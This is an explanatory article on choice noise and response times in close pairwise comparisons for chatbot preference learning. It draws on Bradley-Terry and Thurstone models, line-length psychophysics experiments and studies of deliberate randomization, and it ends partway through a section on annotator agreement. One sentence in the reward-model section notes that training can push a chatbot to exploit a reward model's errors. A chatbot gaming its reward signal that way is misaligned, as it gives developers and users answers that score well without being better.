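# Choice noise and response times in close preference comparisons

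## Pairwise comparisons, preference strength and choice noise

In a pairwise comparison, a person picks which of two options they prefer. Preference learning, a branch of machine learning, uses these choices to estimate what people value. Recommender systems and assistive robots rely on it, but its best-known use is in training chatbots. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the chatbot on their choices. The method works less well when the two options are nearly tied. People hesitate and contradict themselves on such pairs, and many of the algorithms that decide which questions to ask tend to select them.

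### Why systems ask for comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In some domains, they found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores and just as useful for learning. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer, and about an hour of their time was enough to train behaviours such as a backflip, for which nobody had a ready-made formula.

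Another problem with scores is that people use the same scale differently. In the expert aesthetic judgments used in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 percent. The annotators' rankings from pairwise comparisons correlated somewhat better with the group's consensus (0.78 to 0.92) than their ratings did (0.71 to 0.87). Comparisons also suit chatbots because it is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

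People can't judge every possible answer, so developers usually next fit a reward model, which gives each option a score. They train it on the comparisons so that the options people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. For chatbots, the reward model is often a language model with its final output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The chatbot inherits the reward model's errors, and training can push it to exploit them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but it has the same difficulty with close pairs because it relies on the same assumption about how people choose.

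### The utility difference and the Bradley-Terry model

Let u be the utility difference, or how much more a person values the first option than the second. Its sign gives the direction of the preference, and its absolute value is the preference strength. The indifference point is where u = 0. (Machine-learning papers usually call this the decision boundary, which is easy to confuse with the "barrier" in models of response time.) A close comparison is a pair whose u is near zero for the person answering, so a pair that is close for one annotator may be obvious to another.

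The standard assumption about how u produces a choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability p that the person picks the first option is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2u)).

Most papers leave out the 2, which only changes the unit of u. Keeping it is useful because *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until there is enough for a decision. In that model, the choice probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2au)), where a is the amount of evidence a person requires before answering. With a = 1 the two formulas are the same, so the same scale for u can be used for both choices and response times.

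| Utility difference u | Chance of choosing the first option (p) | Chance that two separate answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The last column is p² + (1 − p)², the chance that someone who answers the same question twice, independently, gives the same answer both times. A person with a moderate preference of u = 0.5 picks the better option almost three times in four but repeats their answer only 61 percent of the time.

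In this model, only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score a reward model gives doesn't change the predicted choices. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots, also ranks chatbots this way. In its ranking for the week to 6 September 2026, which 凤凰网 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the top two chatbots scored 1,507 and 1,505 points, with margins of error of 5 and 4. Under the usual Elo formula, a chatbot with a two-point lead is expected to win 50.3 percent of the votes between the two. Those votes come from many people, so they reflect both disagreement between voters and each voter's own inconsistency.

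As u grows, the formula's p approaches 1, which is too high because annotators misread and misclick even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, whatever the pair, which keeps p below 0.95.

### Why one choice shows direction but not strength

Suppose an annotator is judging two pairs of chatbot answers. In the first pair, which Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset called PRISM, the user asks who the president of South Africa is. One chatbot answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The Zuma answer is plainly wrong, so the annotator would pick the other one every time.

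The second pair comes from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). The user asks what people mean by the "nuclear family". Both answers explain it accurately, but one is a little more formal and gives more information. The annotator picks that one, though they might well pick the other on another day.

Both judgments enter the dataset in the same form, for example as a record that the second answer won. If u was 2 in favour of the right president and 0.1 in favour of the more formal definition, a hundred repetitions of each comparison would have split about 98 to 2 and 55 to 45, which would show the difference in strength. But preference datasets typically hold only one comparison for each pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so there is no split to measure. A reward model partly makes up for this by pooling data across pairs. If formal answers beat informal ones only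 slightly more often than not across thousands of pairs, the fitted model will give formality a small weight. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the model identifies similar pairs and how well the Bradley-Terry formula describes the choices.

Repeating the comparisons would not fully solve the problem either. Choice frequencies flatten out as preferences get stronger. At u = 2 about one answer in 55 goes the other way, and at u = 3 about one in 400, so it takes a great many answers to tell the two apart. More fundamentally, choices can be very consistent even when little is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer that fixes an obvious but trivial spelling mistake with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally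 important.

They also prove that no training method that uses only which answer people chose can always find the model a developer would most prefer, because it can't weigh a gain on one request against a loss on another. To address this, they asked annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. The "nuclear family" pair got a value of 0.13, while a pair in which one answer was only the error code "#NAME?" got 6.34.

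### How inconsistent people are

Choice noise is the variation in one person's answers to the same comparison. Psychologists have long measured something similar in perception, the just-noticeable difference, which is the smallest difference people detect at a set rate, often 75 percent correct. For chatbot answers, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small direct measurement. Ten people judged pairs of answers to questions from their own chat histories, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9 percent) where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 pairs (58.6 percent) where they had called it "slightly better".

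According to the last column of the table, those rates correspond to a u of somewhat under 1 and somewhat under 0.5. The match is rough, because the annotators could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that verdict did not count as taking the same side. The samples are also small, and the gap between the two groups is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Still, even "much better" judgments failed to repeat about a quarter of the time, which is a problem for treating single answers as facts about a person. The researchers responded by keeping only the "much better" judgments for their reward model, 291 of the 673 that expressed a preference.

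### Why active selection drifts towards near-ties

Collecting answers from people takes time and money, and many answers add nothing. In active selection, an algorithm chooses which comparison to ask next. It rates each pair in a pool of unanswered pairs by how useful an answer would be, sends the highest-rated pair to a person, updates its estimates and repeats. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the most common uncertainty-based rating is ensemble disagreement, which means training several reward models on the same problem and picking the pair on which their predictions of the winner differ most. Christiano and colleagues used this rule in 2017 and found that it made the results worse in some tasks.

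The drift comes from treating uncertainty about the answer as a sign of usefulness. A prediction is least certain at the indifference point, p = 0.5. Some methods explicitly target pairs near this point. One of the baselines in *CoAct* (2026) selects the pairs whose order the model predicts with the least certainty, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) prioritizes near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. That reasoning is sound for Zhao and Jun's goal of getting the direction right for every pair in the pool, because a pair whose direction is already clear needs no more answers, even if its exact u is still uncertain. Fisher information, which measures how precisely one answer pins down an unknown quantity, is also low for questions whose answers are almost certain.

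In an example from *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019), a household robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely at the start. In theory, the most efficient question cuts this range in half, so the robot asks the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but no owner can tell the two speeds apart. The paper also proves that a pair of identical options is a perfect solution under volume removal, a popular rule for selecting questions that is based on halving. It argues that the rule had worked in practice because the search usually got stuck on some other question before reaching that one.

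*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an active method that instead picks pairs with a large estimated gap. In DPO training on freshly generated answers, it did barely better than random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. AI judges chose between the answers in those experiments, so the results don't show how well either strategy would work when human choices are inconsistent.

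### Noisy answers and uninformative answers

The design of a data collection depends on two questions. The first is whether answers to close comparisons are mostly noise and, if so, whether they are still worth paying for. At u = 0.1, a person goes against their own preference 45 times in 100, but such noisy answers can still be informative. An answer is noisy if it is hard to predict even for someone who knows the person's preferences perfectly, and uninformative if it leaves the learner's estimates unchanged.

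The annotator's choice in the South African pair has almost no noise, but a reward model that has already seen thousands of factual blunders predicts it correctly and learns nothing from it. When the two answers are identical, the choice is pure noise, and the model again learns nothing. Any single verdict on the "nuclear family" pair is nearly random, but if the reward model had been giving formality a large weight, a run of split verdicts would show that the weight was wrong.

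Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made this distinction for classification in general, separating uncertainty about the model from uncertainty in the observation. A selection rule that ignores the difference can keep querying near the indifference point long after the answers have stopped being informative. They propose choosing questions on which the learner is unsure overall but each of its candidate explanations makes a confident prediction. Bıyık and colleagues apply the same idea to people, favouring questions whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can easily give.

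### Whether time or confidence can supply the missing strength

Response times might restore the information about preference strength that choices lose. They are the easiest candidate to collect, since software can record them without asking anyone to do more. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product they see. The choices are almost all the same and reveal little, but a quick skip suggests firm dislike and a slow one suggests that the customer was tempted. In that paper's analysis, response times help most when preferences are strong and add little when they are weak, which limits their use for near-ties.

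The other option is to ask people how strongly they prefer their choice, or how sure they are of it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether such labels predict another annotator's choice in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators judge the same pair of chatbot answers and mark how strong their preference is. The labels helped only slightly. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher where they gave strong evidence of a preference than where they gave weak evidence. This measures agreement between people, and a person can hold a strong preference that others don't share, so the figure may understate how well the labels describe the annotator who gave them.

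## Measuring the smallest difference people can tell apart

Psychologists have studied choice noise since the nineteenth century, mostly with weights, lights and lines, where the experimenter knows the right answer. Their field, psychophysics, relates physical quantities to what people perceive. To measure the just-noticeable difference for line length, an experimenter shows people pairs of lines that differ by various amounts, repeats each pair many times and asks which line is longer. The experimenter then plots the share of correct answers against the difference in length and fits a curve. The just-noticeable difference is the difference at which the curve reaches 75 percent correct, halfway between guessing and never making a mistake.

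Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, ran an experiment of this type with 119 people, who made 14,280 choices. Participants were paid more the longer the line they chose, so they had a reason to look for the longer one. They saw one line at a time but could switch back and forth for as long as they liked. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for three lengths of the longer line. Each percentage is based on 238 choices.

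| Difference (pixels) | Longer line 160 pixels | Longer line 240 pixels | Longer line 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| 3 | 66.4 | 63.9 | 55.0 |
| 5 | 76.1 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| 10 | 89.5 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| 15 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 84.0 |
| 20 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 90.8 |
| 30 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 95.8 |
| 40 | 100 | 99.6 | 97.1 |

Logistic curves fitted to these columns reach 75 percent at about 5, 7 and 10 pixels. The last figure is the least certain, since a straight line between the 5-pixel and 10-pixel results would put it at 8. The fitted curve is flatter because people still erred 3 percent of the time at 40 pixels, a difference of almost two centimetres. Some of those errors were probably slips.

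### From thresholds to a scale

All three thresholds are about 3 percent of the longer line. They follow Weber's law, named after the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber: the smallest increase people notice is a roughly constant fraction of the starting amount. In 1860 Gustav Fechner used this law to measure sensation. He assumed that every just-noticeable step feels equally large, so he could measure the distance between two sensations by counting the steps between them. With steps of 3 percent, going from 160 to 320 pixels takes ln 2 / ln 1.03, or about 23 steps. Going from 320 to 640 takes another 23, although it adds twice as many pixels. Perceived length therefore grows with the logarithm of actual length. The line data fit this fairly well. In all six versions of Duffy and Smith's statistical model, the logarithm of length predicted choices better than length did.

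Fechner's method needs a physical quantity to start from, and the quality of a chatbot's answer has no physical measure. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, removed that requirement in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from choice noise. The same handwriting sample, for example, can look a little better on one day than on another. Thurstone assumed that each option produces an impression that varies around an average, and he defined the scale so that these impressions follow a normal distribution. In his model, a person comparing two options picks whichever gives the better impression at that moment.

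Suppose the average impressions of two samples are S₁ and S₂, and each impression varies independently with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two impressions then has a standard deviation of √2σ, and the chance of choosing the first sample is

p = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / (√2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If someone chooses the first sample 75 percent of the time, a normal table gives 0.674 for the expression in brackets. The distance between the samples is therefore 0.674 × 1.414σ, or 0.95σ. Call that one unit. If people choose a third sample over the first 91 percent of the time, it is two units better.

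The same unit works for the Bradley-Terry model, where a 75 percent choice rate means odds of three to one and a utility difference u of 0.55. Each additional unit triples the odds.

| Distance in units | Utility difference u | Thurstone's model | Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 63% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 98% | 96% |

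The choice of model makes no practical difference for close comparisons. Where the models differ, the line data support Bradley-Terry, whose logistic curve fitted better than the normal curve in 17 of Duffy and Smith's 18 model comparisons. In simulations, their test identified the true curve at least 92 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that impressions of all options vary equally, an assumption Thurstone recommended only for rough work. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example where this assumption fails. People prefer specimen B to A and specimen C to B at the same rate, 71 percent, but impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. The distance from B to C is therefore 1.5 times the distance from A to B. A 60–40 split between two chatbot answers could likewise mean a small gap between clear answers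 or a larger gap between confusing ones.

Researchers who study image quality routinely use the 75 percent unit. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, call it a JOD and provide software that converts choices into JODs. *Holographic Parallax Improves 3D Perceptual Realism*, a 2024 study of 3D displays, used this software to score its images, partly because comparing suits non-experts better than rating. The idea is just as old for text, since Thurstone proposed using it for scales of English composition. Arena's chatbot ranking can also be converted to this unit. One unit is 191 Elo points, so the two-point lead at the top of the September ranking was about a hundredth of a unit.

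In most of these scales, 75 percent is the share of people who choose an option, while a single annotator's threshold is based on that person's repeated answers. Thurstone thought reasoning about one observer could be extended to a group as long as prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. Chatbot annotators are often split in this way. If half of them always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, the votes divide evenly even though every annotator is consistent.

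### Smooth or flat near the indifference point

In both models, accuracy falls smoothly towards 50 percent as the difference shrinks, but people still pick the better option slightly more often than not unless the difference is zero. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a different picture in 1956, using an example that Duffy and Smith (2024) retell in *The random thickness of indifference*. In a long row of cups of coffee, the first has no sugar, the second has one gram, the third has two, and so on. A person would be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last.

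Luce called this structure a semiorder. A person prefers one option to another only if the utility difference exceeds a threshold, and smaller differences have no effect. Luce's version contains no randomness, so it doesn't specify what people do when they have to choose between two cups that taste the same. If they guess, their accuracy is 50 percent for every difference below the threshold.

Active selection tends to pick pairs in this region, so it matters whether the curve there is smooth or flat. If it is smooth, people still choose the preferred option 57 percent of the time when a pair is a quarter of a unit apart, and a little over 400 answers give an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference. If it is flat, the answers carry no information about direction, and even a thousand of them would not reveal it. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to those answers could also mislead, because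 the even split would count as growing evidence that the options are equally good, when the gap could be anything up to the threshold.

The line experiments rule out a wide flat region, at least for lengths. The 2023 experiment included ten pairs that differed by 2 pixels, less than a millimetre, with the longer line between 232 and 250 pixels. Participants chose the longer line in 57.9 percent of 2,380 trials. That is far more than the 50 percent expected from guessing, even though the difference was little more than a quarter of the 7-pixel threshold.

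The evidence is less clear for a difference of 1 pixel. In the 2024 experiment, 113 people judged 12 pairs of lines in which the longer line was always 240 pixels. They judged each pair five times with a forced choice and five times with an extra button that left the decision to a computerised coin flip. In the forced choices, accuracy was 99 percent for differences of 30 pixels, 91 percent for 15, 74 percent for 7 and 57 percent for 2. At 1 pixel it was 49.7 percent (281 of 565), which looks like guessing. But when the same people could opt out and still chose a line, they picked the longer one 259 times and the shorter one 201 times, a margin that guessing would rarely produce. Duffy and Smith conclude that people's perception probably isn't constant even across a single pixel. Accuracy across the two sets combined is 52.7 percent, which is consistent with both guessing and the smooth curve's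 prediction of about 54 percent.

The coin-flip button tests Luce's picture more directly. If people were indifferent below a threshold, they should have pressed it every time for the smallest differences, particularly as they lost very little by choosing wrongly between those lines. They pressed it in only 105 of the 565 trials at 1 pixel, and just one person did so all five times. Use of the button also did not fall sharply at any particular difference, and was still 14 percent at 9 pixels, where forced choices were 80 percent correct. In 518 cases a participant pressed the button at least once for a given pair, but in only three of these did they press it on all five trials. Twenty-one people never used it.

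Participants who were more averse to risk used the button more, as did those who thought the coin flip favoured other participants, so button use reflected more than perception. A semiorder could still describe these results if the impressions or the threshold varied from trial to trial, and Duffy and Smith discuss such models. But these models also produce a smooth curve when averaged over many trials. A smooth curve is the better starting assumption for someone designing a data collection, provided they test it on their own material.

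### Wrong answers take longer

Response times rose as the lines became more similar. In Duffy and Smith's 2023 analysis, correct choices were about a second faster than wrong ones on average, after adjusting for the person and the difference in length. The gap was about 2.3 seconds at the start and shrank by roughly 20 milliseconds per trial. Its size is uncertain because their checks suggested that the analysis in seconds had not fully separated the effect from other differences between people and pairs. The analysis of log response times passed those checks and also found that correct choices were faster.

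In the 2024 experiment, wrong forced choices were again slower than right ones. When the coin flip was available, people took even longer to choose it than to choose the wrong line. *An economist and a psychologist form a line* (Duffy and Smith, 2020) also found the pattern beyond pairs, in an experiment where 112 people chose among two to six lines.

Slow answers are therefore more likely to be wrong in these experiments, but that may depend on the instructions. According to the 2020 paper, earlier studies found that errors were faster than correct answers when the experimenter stressed speed. Annotators who earn a fixed amount per comparison have a similar reason to hurry. Paying them more may not make them more accurate. In the 2023 experiment, doubling the pay led people to look at the lines more often but did not improve their accuracy.

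### What carries over from lengths to preferences

Duffy and Smith used lines as a stand-in for utility because researchers can't observe which option a person truly prefers in an ordinary choice experiment. The smooth curve and the inconsistent use of an indifference option probably carry over to preferences, since both would follow from impressions that vary from moment to moment. The 3 percent threshold is specific to line length, so it does not carry over.

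A bigger problem is that preferences have no outside standard of correctness. Researchers can ask each question several times and treat the person's majority answer as correct, but this makes people look more accurate than they are. Someone who guesses at random on five repetitions will agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time on average. A safer measure is how often two separate answers to the same question agree, which is 62.5 percent of the time for a pair one unit apart.

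Lines also differ in only one respect, while one chatbot answer may be clearer and the other more complete. A person who weighs several qualities can, as Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single scale can represent such a cycle.

The 2023 line experiment used 56 sets of three lines to test whether people judge length on a single scale. If they do, they should choose the longest line over the shortest at least as reliably as they choose the longer line in either of the two closer pairs. This held in 54 of the 56 sets, and simulated participants with a single scale typically produced two exceptions as well. If annotators' preferences fail this test by a wide margin, a single threshold for them has little meaning.

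### Estimating a threshold for your own annotators

The following procedure adapts the line experiments to chatbot answers.

1. Create pairs whose order you know. For example, take a good answer and insert one, two, four or eight factual errors. Use about eight differences, from barely detectable to obvious. The gap between a reward model's scores can replace the number of errors, but mistakes in those scores will flatten the curve and make the annotators look less sensitive than they are.

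2. Add some identical pairs to detect a habit of choosing one side, and some very easy pairs to detect slips. Put the better answer on each side equally often. In the 2024 line experiment, people chose the longer line about 7 percentage points less often when it was on the right. Mix easy and hard pairs too, because accuracy declined slightly over the session.

3. Make annotators choose one of the two answers. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against offering ties in this kind of experiment because they complicate the model.

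4. Collect about 50 answers at each of the eight differences. With line data like those for 240 pixels, that would fix the threshold to within about 20 percent either way.

5. Fit the curve p = s/2 + (1 − s) / (1 + exp(−(b + kd))). Here p is the chance of choosing the first answer, and d is the difference in quality, positive when the first answer is better. The share of random answers is s, b is the side habit, and k is the annotator's sensitivity. Without slips or a side habit, the 75 percent point is 1.1/k. If there are too few answers to fit everyone separately, use one k for the group but give each person their own b. In the 2023 line data, allowing for personal side habits improved the fit far more than allowing for personal sensitivity.

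6. Look closely at unusual annotators before excluding anyone. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk investigate people who score around 1.5 or more on their measure of unusualness. In their example, one of 18 observers scored 2.72, but they kept that person because most of the answers followed the same pattern as everyone else's. To get a margin of error for the group threshold, repeatedly draw a new sample of annotators from the original group, with replacement, and refit the curve.

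7. Test for a flat region by collecting at least 400 further answers at a quarter of the threshold. A smooth curve predicts that about 57 percent will be correct. A result close to 50 percent suggests that active selection should avoid pairs this close.

If the threshold is four factual errors, a two-error difference is half a unit, or a u of about 0.27. This conversion applies only to factual errors. The same annotators may be much more or less sensitive to tone or length, so each of those needs its own set of graded pairs.

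## Finding out why answers to close comparisons vary

Suppose a hundred annotators compare the same two chatbot answers and fifty choose each one. They may all have a very weak preference and choose with random error. Some may not have been paying attention, or may have varied their choices on purpose. Others may have had no preference until they were asked, and then formed one from whatever they noticed first. Or half of them may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, collecting more choices averages out random error but doesn't settle a real disagreement.

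### Asking each person twice

The most useful test is to ask the same people the same question again. If someone chooses the first option with probability p each time, independently, the chance that they switch is 2p(1 − p). If everyone has p = 0.5, the vote is even and half the people switch. If half the people have p = 0.95 and the other half have p = 0.05, the vote is still even, but only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent switch. Among a hundred people, that is about 50 switches in the first case and 9 or 10 in the second, so the two are easy to tell apart.

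Most groups fall somewhere in between. Let s be the chance that one person switches and d the chance that two different people disagree. The share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people is then

1 − s/d.

In both examples d is 0.5, so the share is 0 in the first and 0.81 in the second. Most projects can't afford a hundred annotators per pair, but they can average s and d over many pairs that are about equally close.

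When a comparison is repeated, people who remember their first answer may give it again, which makes random error look like disagreement between people. A longer gap between the two attempts reduces this problem but gives people more time to change their minds. Someone who picks the left-hand answer whenever they are unsure will seem perfectly consistent on those comparisons if the sides stay the same, and will switch every time if the sides are reversed. Reversing the sides in half of the repeats reveals this habit.

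A low switching rate points to real disagreement. A high one could have any of the other four causes, which need further tests.

| Cause | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| Weak preference with random error | People switch more often the closer the pair is |
| Lapses of attention | People also switch on very easy pairs |
| Deliberate randomization | People switch even when they know they are answering the same question again, and some choose a coin flip if they can |
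| Preference made up on the spot | Answers change more when the wording or context changes than when the same question is repeated |
| Real disagreement | Different people disagree much more often than one person switches |

Lapses are the easiest to measure. Someone with a firm preference who answers one question in ten at random chooses the preferred option with probability p = 0.95 and switches 9.5 percent of the time, so the switching rate on very easy pairs is close to the lapse rate. The lottery experiment in Adamo and Coricelli's *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* included three questions in which one lottery was plainly better than the other. Twelve of the 49 students still switched on at least one.

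### Whether people vary their answers on purpose

Under the Bradley-Terry model, switching answers is a sign of a small utility difference u. That inference would be unreliable if people switched because they liked variety. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this with 80 students and ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries. In one of the harder questions, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability, and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

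In the first part of the experiment, the students answered each question three times, with other questions in between, and didn't know that questions would repeat. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row and knew this in advance. The computer picked a single round from the two parts to pay out, so that students had no reason to build a balanced portfolio of lotteries.

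When the repeats were spaced, 90 percent of the students switched at least once, compared with 71 percent when they were consecutive. Nearly all the switching happened on the four hard questions, where neither lottery was obviously better. On each of these, 39 to 51 percent switched with spaced repeats and 33 to 48 percent with consecutive ones.

Other evidence suggested that the students did this on purpose. Twenty-nine percent of them paid a token at least once to have the computer flip a coin. On hard questions with consecutive repeats, the median response time was 7 seconds for the first answer and 2 seconds for each of the next two, barely enough time to move the mouse. Of 52 students who had switched in this part, 41 said they had done so deliberately, usually to hedge. People also switched in choices that didn't involve lotteries. In short follow-up experiments with three consecutive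 repeats, 34 percent of 47 people switched between two payment schedules, and 42 percent of 57 switched between two ways of dividing money among three people.

Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that deliberate randomization was the main cause. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that people don't weigh the options afresh when they are asked the same question again immediately. They acknowledge that their data can't rule out a model in which new noise arises each time the question is asked.

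In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) defend the older explanation, that people switch because their preference is weak. They point out that the average payouts of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so the hard questions were also the close ones.

They then tested deliberate randomization directly. In their first experiment, 103 students chose between two lotteries in each of 37 pairs, four times per pair, with the repeats spaced out. Afterwards, the students chose an urn for each pair. Every urn held four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, and a random draw decided which lottery the student got. A student who wanted the first lottery three times in four could pick an urn with three balls for it. If students had switched between lotteries earlier to produce such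 a mixture, the proportions in their urns should match their earlier choices.

They matched in only 144 of the 945 cases (15 percent) in which a student picked a mixed urn. Even a student who randomized afresh each time, with the urn's proportions, would produce an exact match only about 40 percent of the time. In 581 of the 945 cases (61 percent), the student had chosen the same lottery all four times, which would happen about 25 percent of the time with such randomizing. In about half of the cases where students had switched, they later picked an urn that held only one of the lotteries.

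Students switched more often and picked more mixed urns when the pair was closer, so a weak preference could explain both behaviors. In a later experiment with 221 people, participants chose a coin flip 11.9 percent of the time when it was free and 4.5 percent when it cost money. Thirty-one of them said they had noticed the repeats and had not tried to be consistent, but only ten of those 31 mentioned hedging or something similar.

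One result doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation. When students chose between a guaranteed 103 tokens and a guaranteed 98, only 4 of the 103 students ever switched, although the difference was smaller than in most of the hard questions. A small difference is easy to judge if one option is better in every respect. The same probably applies to the trivial spelling mistake in Whitfill and Slocum's example.

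Supporters of deliberate randomization can reply that all the repeated choices in these new experiments were spaced apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that the consecutive repeats are convincing evidence that some people like to randomize when the opportunity is obvious, but they suggest that announcing the repeats may have led participants to think variety was expected.

Two replications have not settled the question. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, used new lotteries with 109 students. On hard pairs, students switched at least once in 38.4 percent of cases when the repeats were spaced out and 27.1 percent when they were consecutive. Part of that drop arose because students saw each pair four times in the spaced part but only three times in the consecutive part. If answers were equally noisy in both parts, having one fewer repeat would by itself have lowered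 the figure to between 30 and 33 percent. Knowing about the repeats therefore made little difference, as one would expect if the switching was deliberate or if new noise arose every time.

Manghi and colleagues argue that switching comes from conflict between attributes, such as when one option has a higher chance of the top prize but also a higher chance of winning nothing, and is unrelated to how close the average payouts are. But once their analysis accounts for such conflicts, people switch less when the average payouts are further apart.

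In the other replication, Adamo and Coricelli found that 84 percent of students switched at least once when repeats of a question were spaced out, and 65 percent did when the repeats were consecutive. But on hard questions, students who switched in one part were not noticeably more likely to switch in the other. This is evidence against a single deliberate habit causing both kinds of switching, but with only 49 students, they could easily have missed a modest link.

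Annotators normally see any repeated pairs far apart and have no winnings to hedge, so random error better explains most of their switching on close pairs. Consistency checks should also space repeats apart, because consecutive ones may encourage people to vary their answers.

### Preferences made up on the spot

A more radical possibility is that the person had no preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often true of the answers used to train chatbots, especially on questions about values. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They separate non-attitudes, where people answer without having a preference, from constructed preferences, which people form during the task from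 whatever seems important then.

Their evidence comes from two datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, they found 44 cases in which one annotator gave the same answer scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

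In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of requests.

The 44 cases include only inconsistent scores, so they don't show that most answers are non-attitudes. The classification also depends heavily on content. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little reason to prefer anything. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may produce part of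 this difference.

The best reply to the argument is that both datasets contain ratings, and the case for comparisons is stronger. The person who scored the greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may have had no fixed idea of what 50 means, but might still have preferred the greeting to a rude reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than rating them, and that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that someone who chooses an answer in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on.

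Their remaining objection is that noise models don't distinguish this person from someone with no preference or someone reacting to the wording. Developers should leave out or downweight answers from someone with no preference, but address a wording effect by changing the question. No one yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

Researchers can test for constructed preferences by repeating some comparisons with the same wording and others with different wording. Suppose an annotator chooses the first answer 80 percent of the time when the instructions ask which is more "helpful", and 40 percent of the time when they ask which is more "useful". The annotator will switch answers in 40 percent of repeats with the same wording, averaged over the two wordings, and in 56 percent of repeats with different wording. The extra 16 percentage points are the square of the 0.4 change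 in the probability of choosing the first answer, so a change of 0.1 would add only one point and would be very hard to detect. If the wording pushes most people in the same direction, it is easier to give each version to a random half of the annotators and compare the votes.

### Agreement between annotators and within one annotator

Published agreement figures usually measure how often different people agree. In *TaP* (2025), annotators judged 300 pairs of chatbot answers, with ties allowed, and agreed nearly 80 percent of the time. The paper compares this with a range of 60 to 75 percent.

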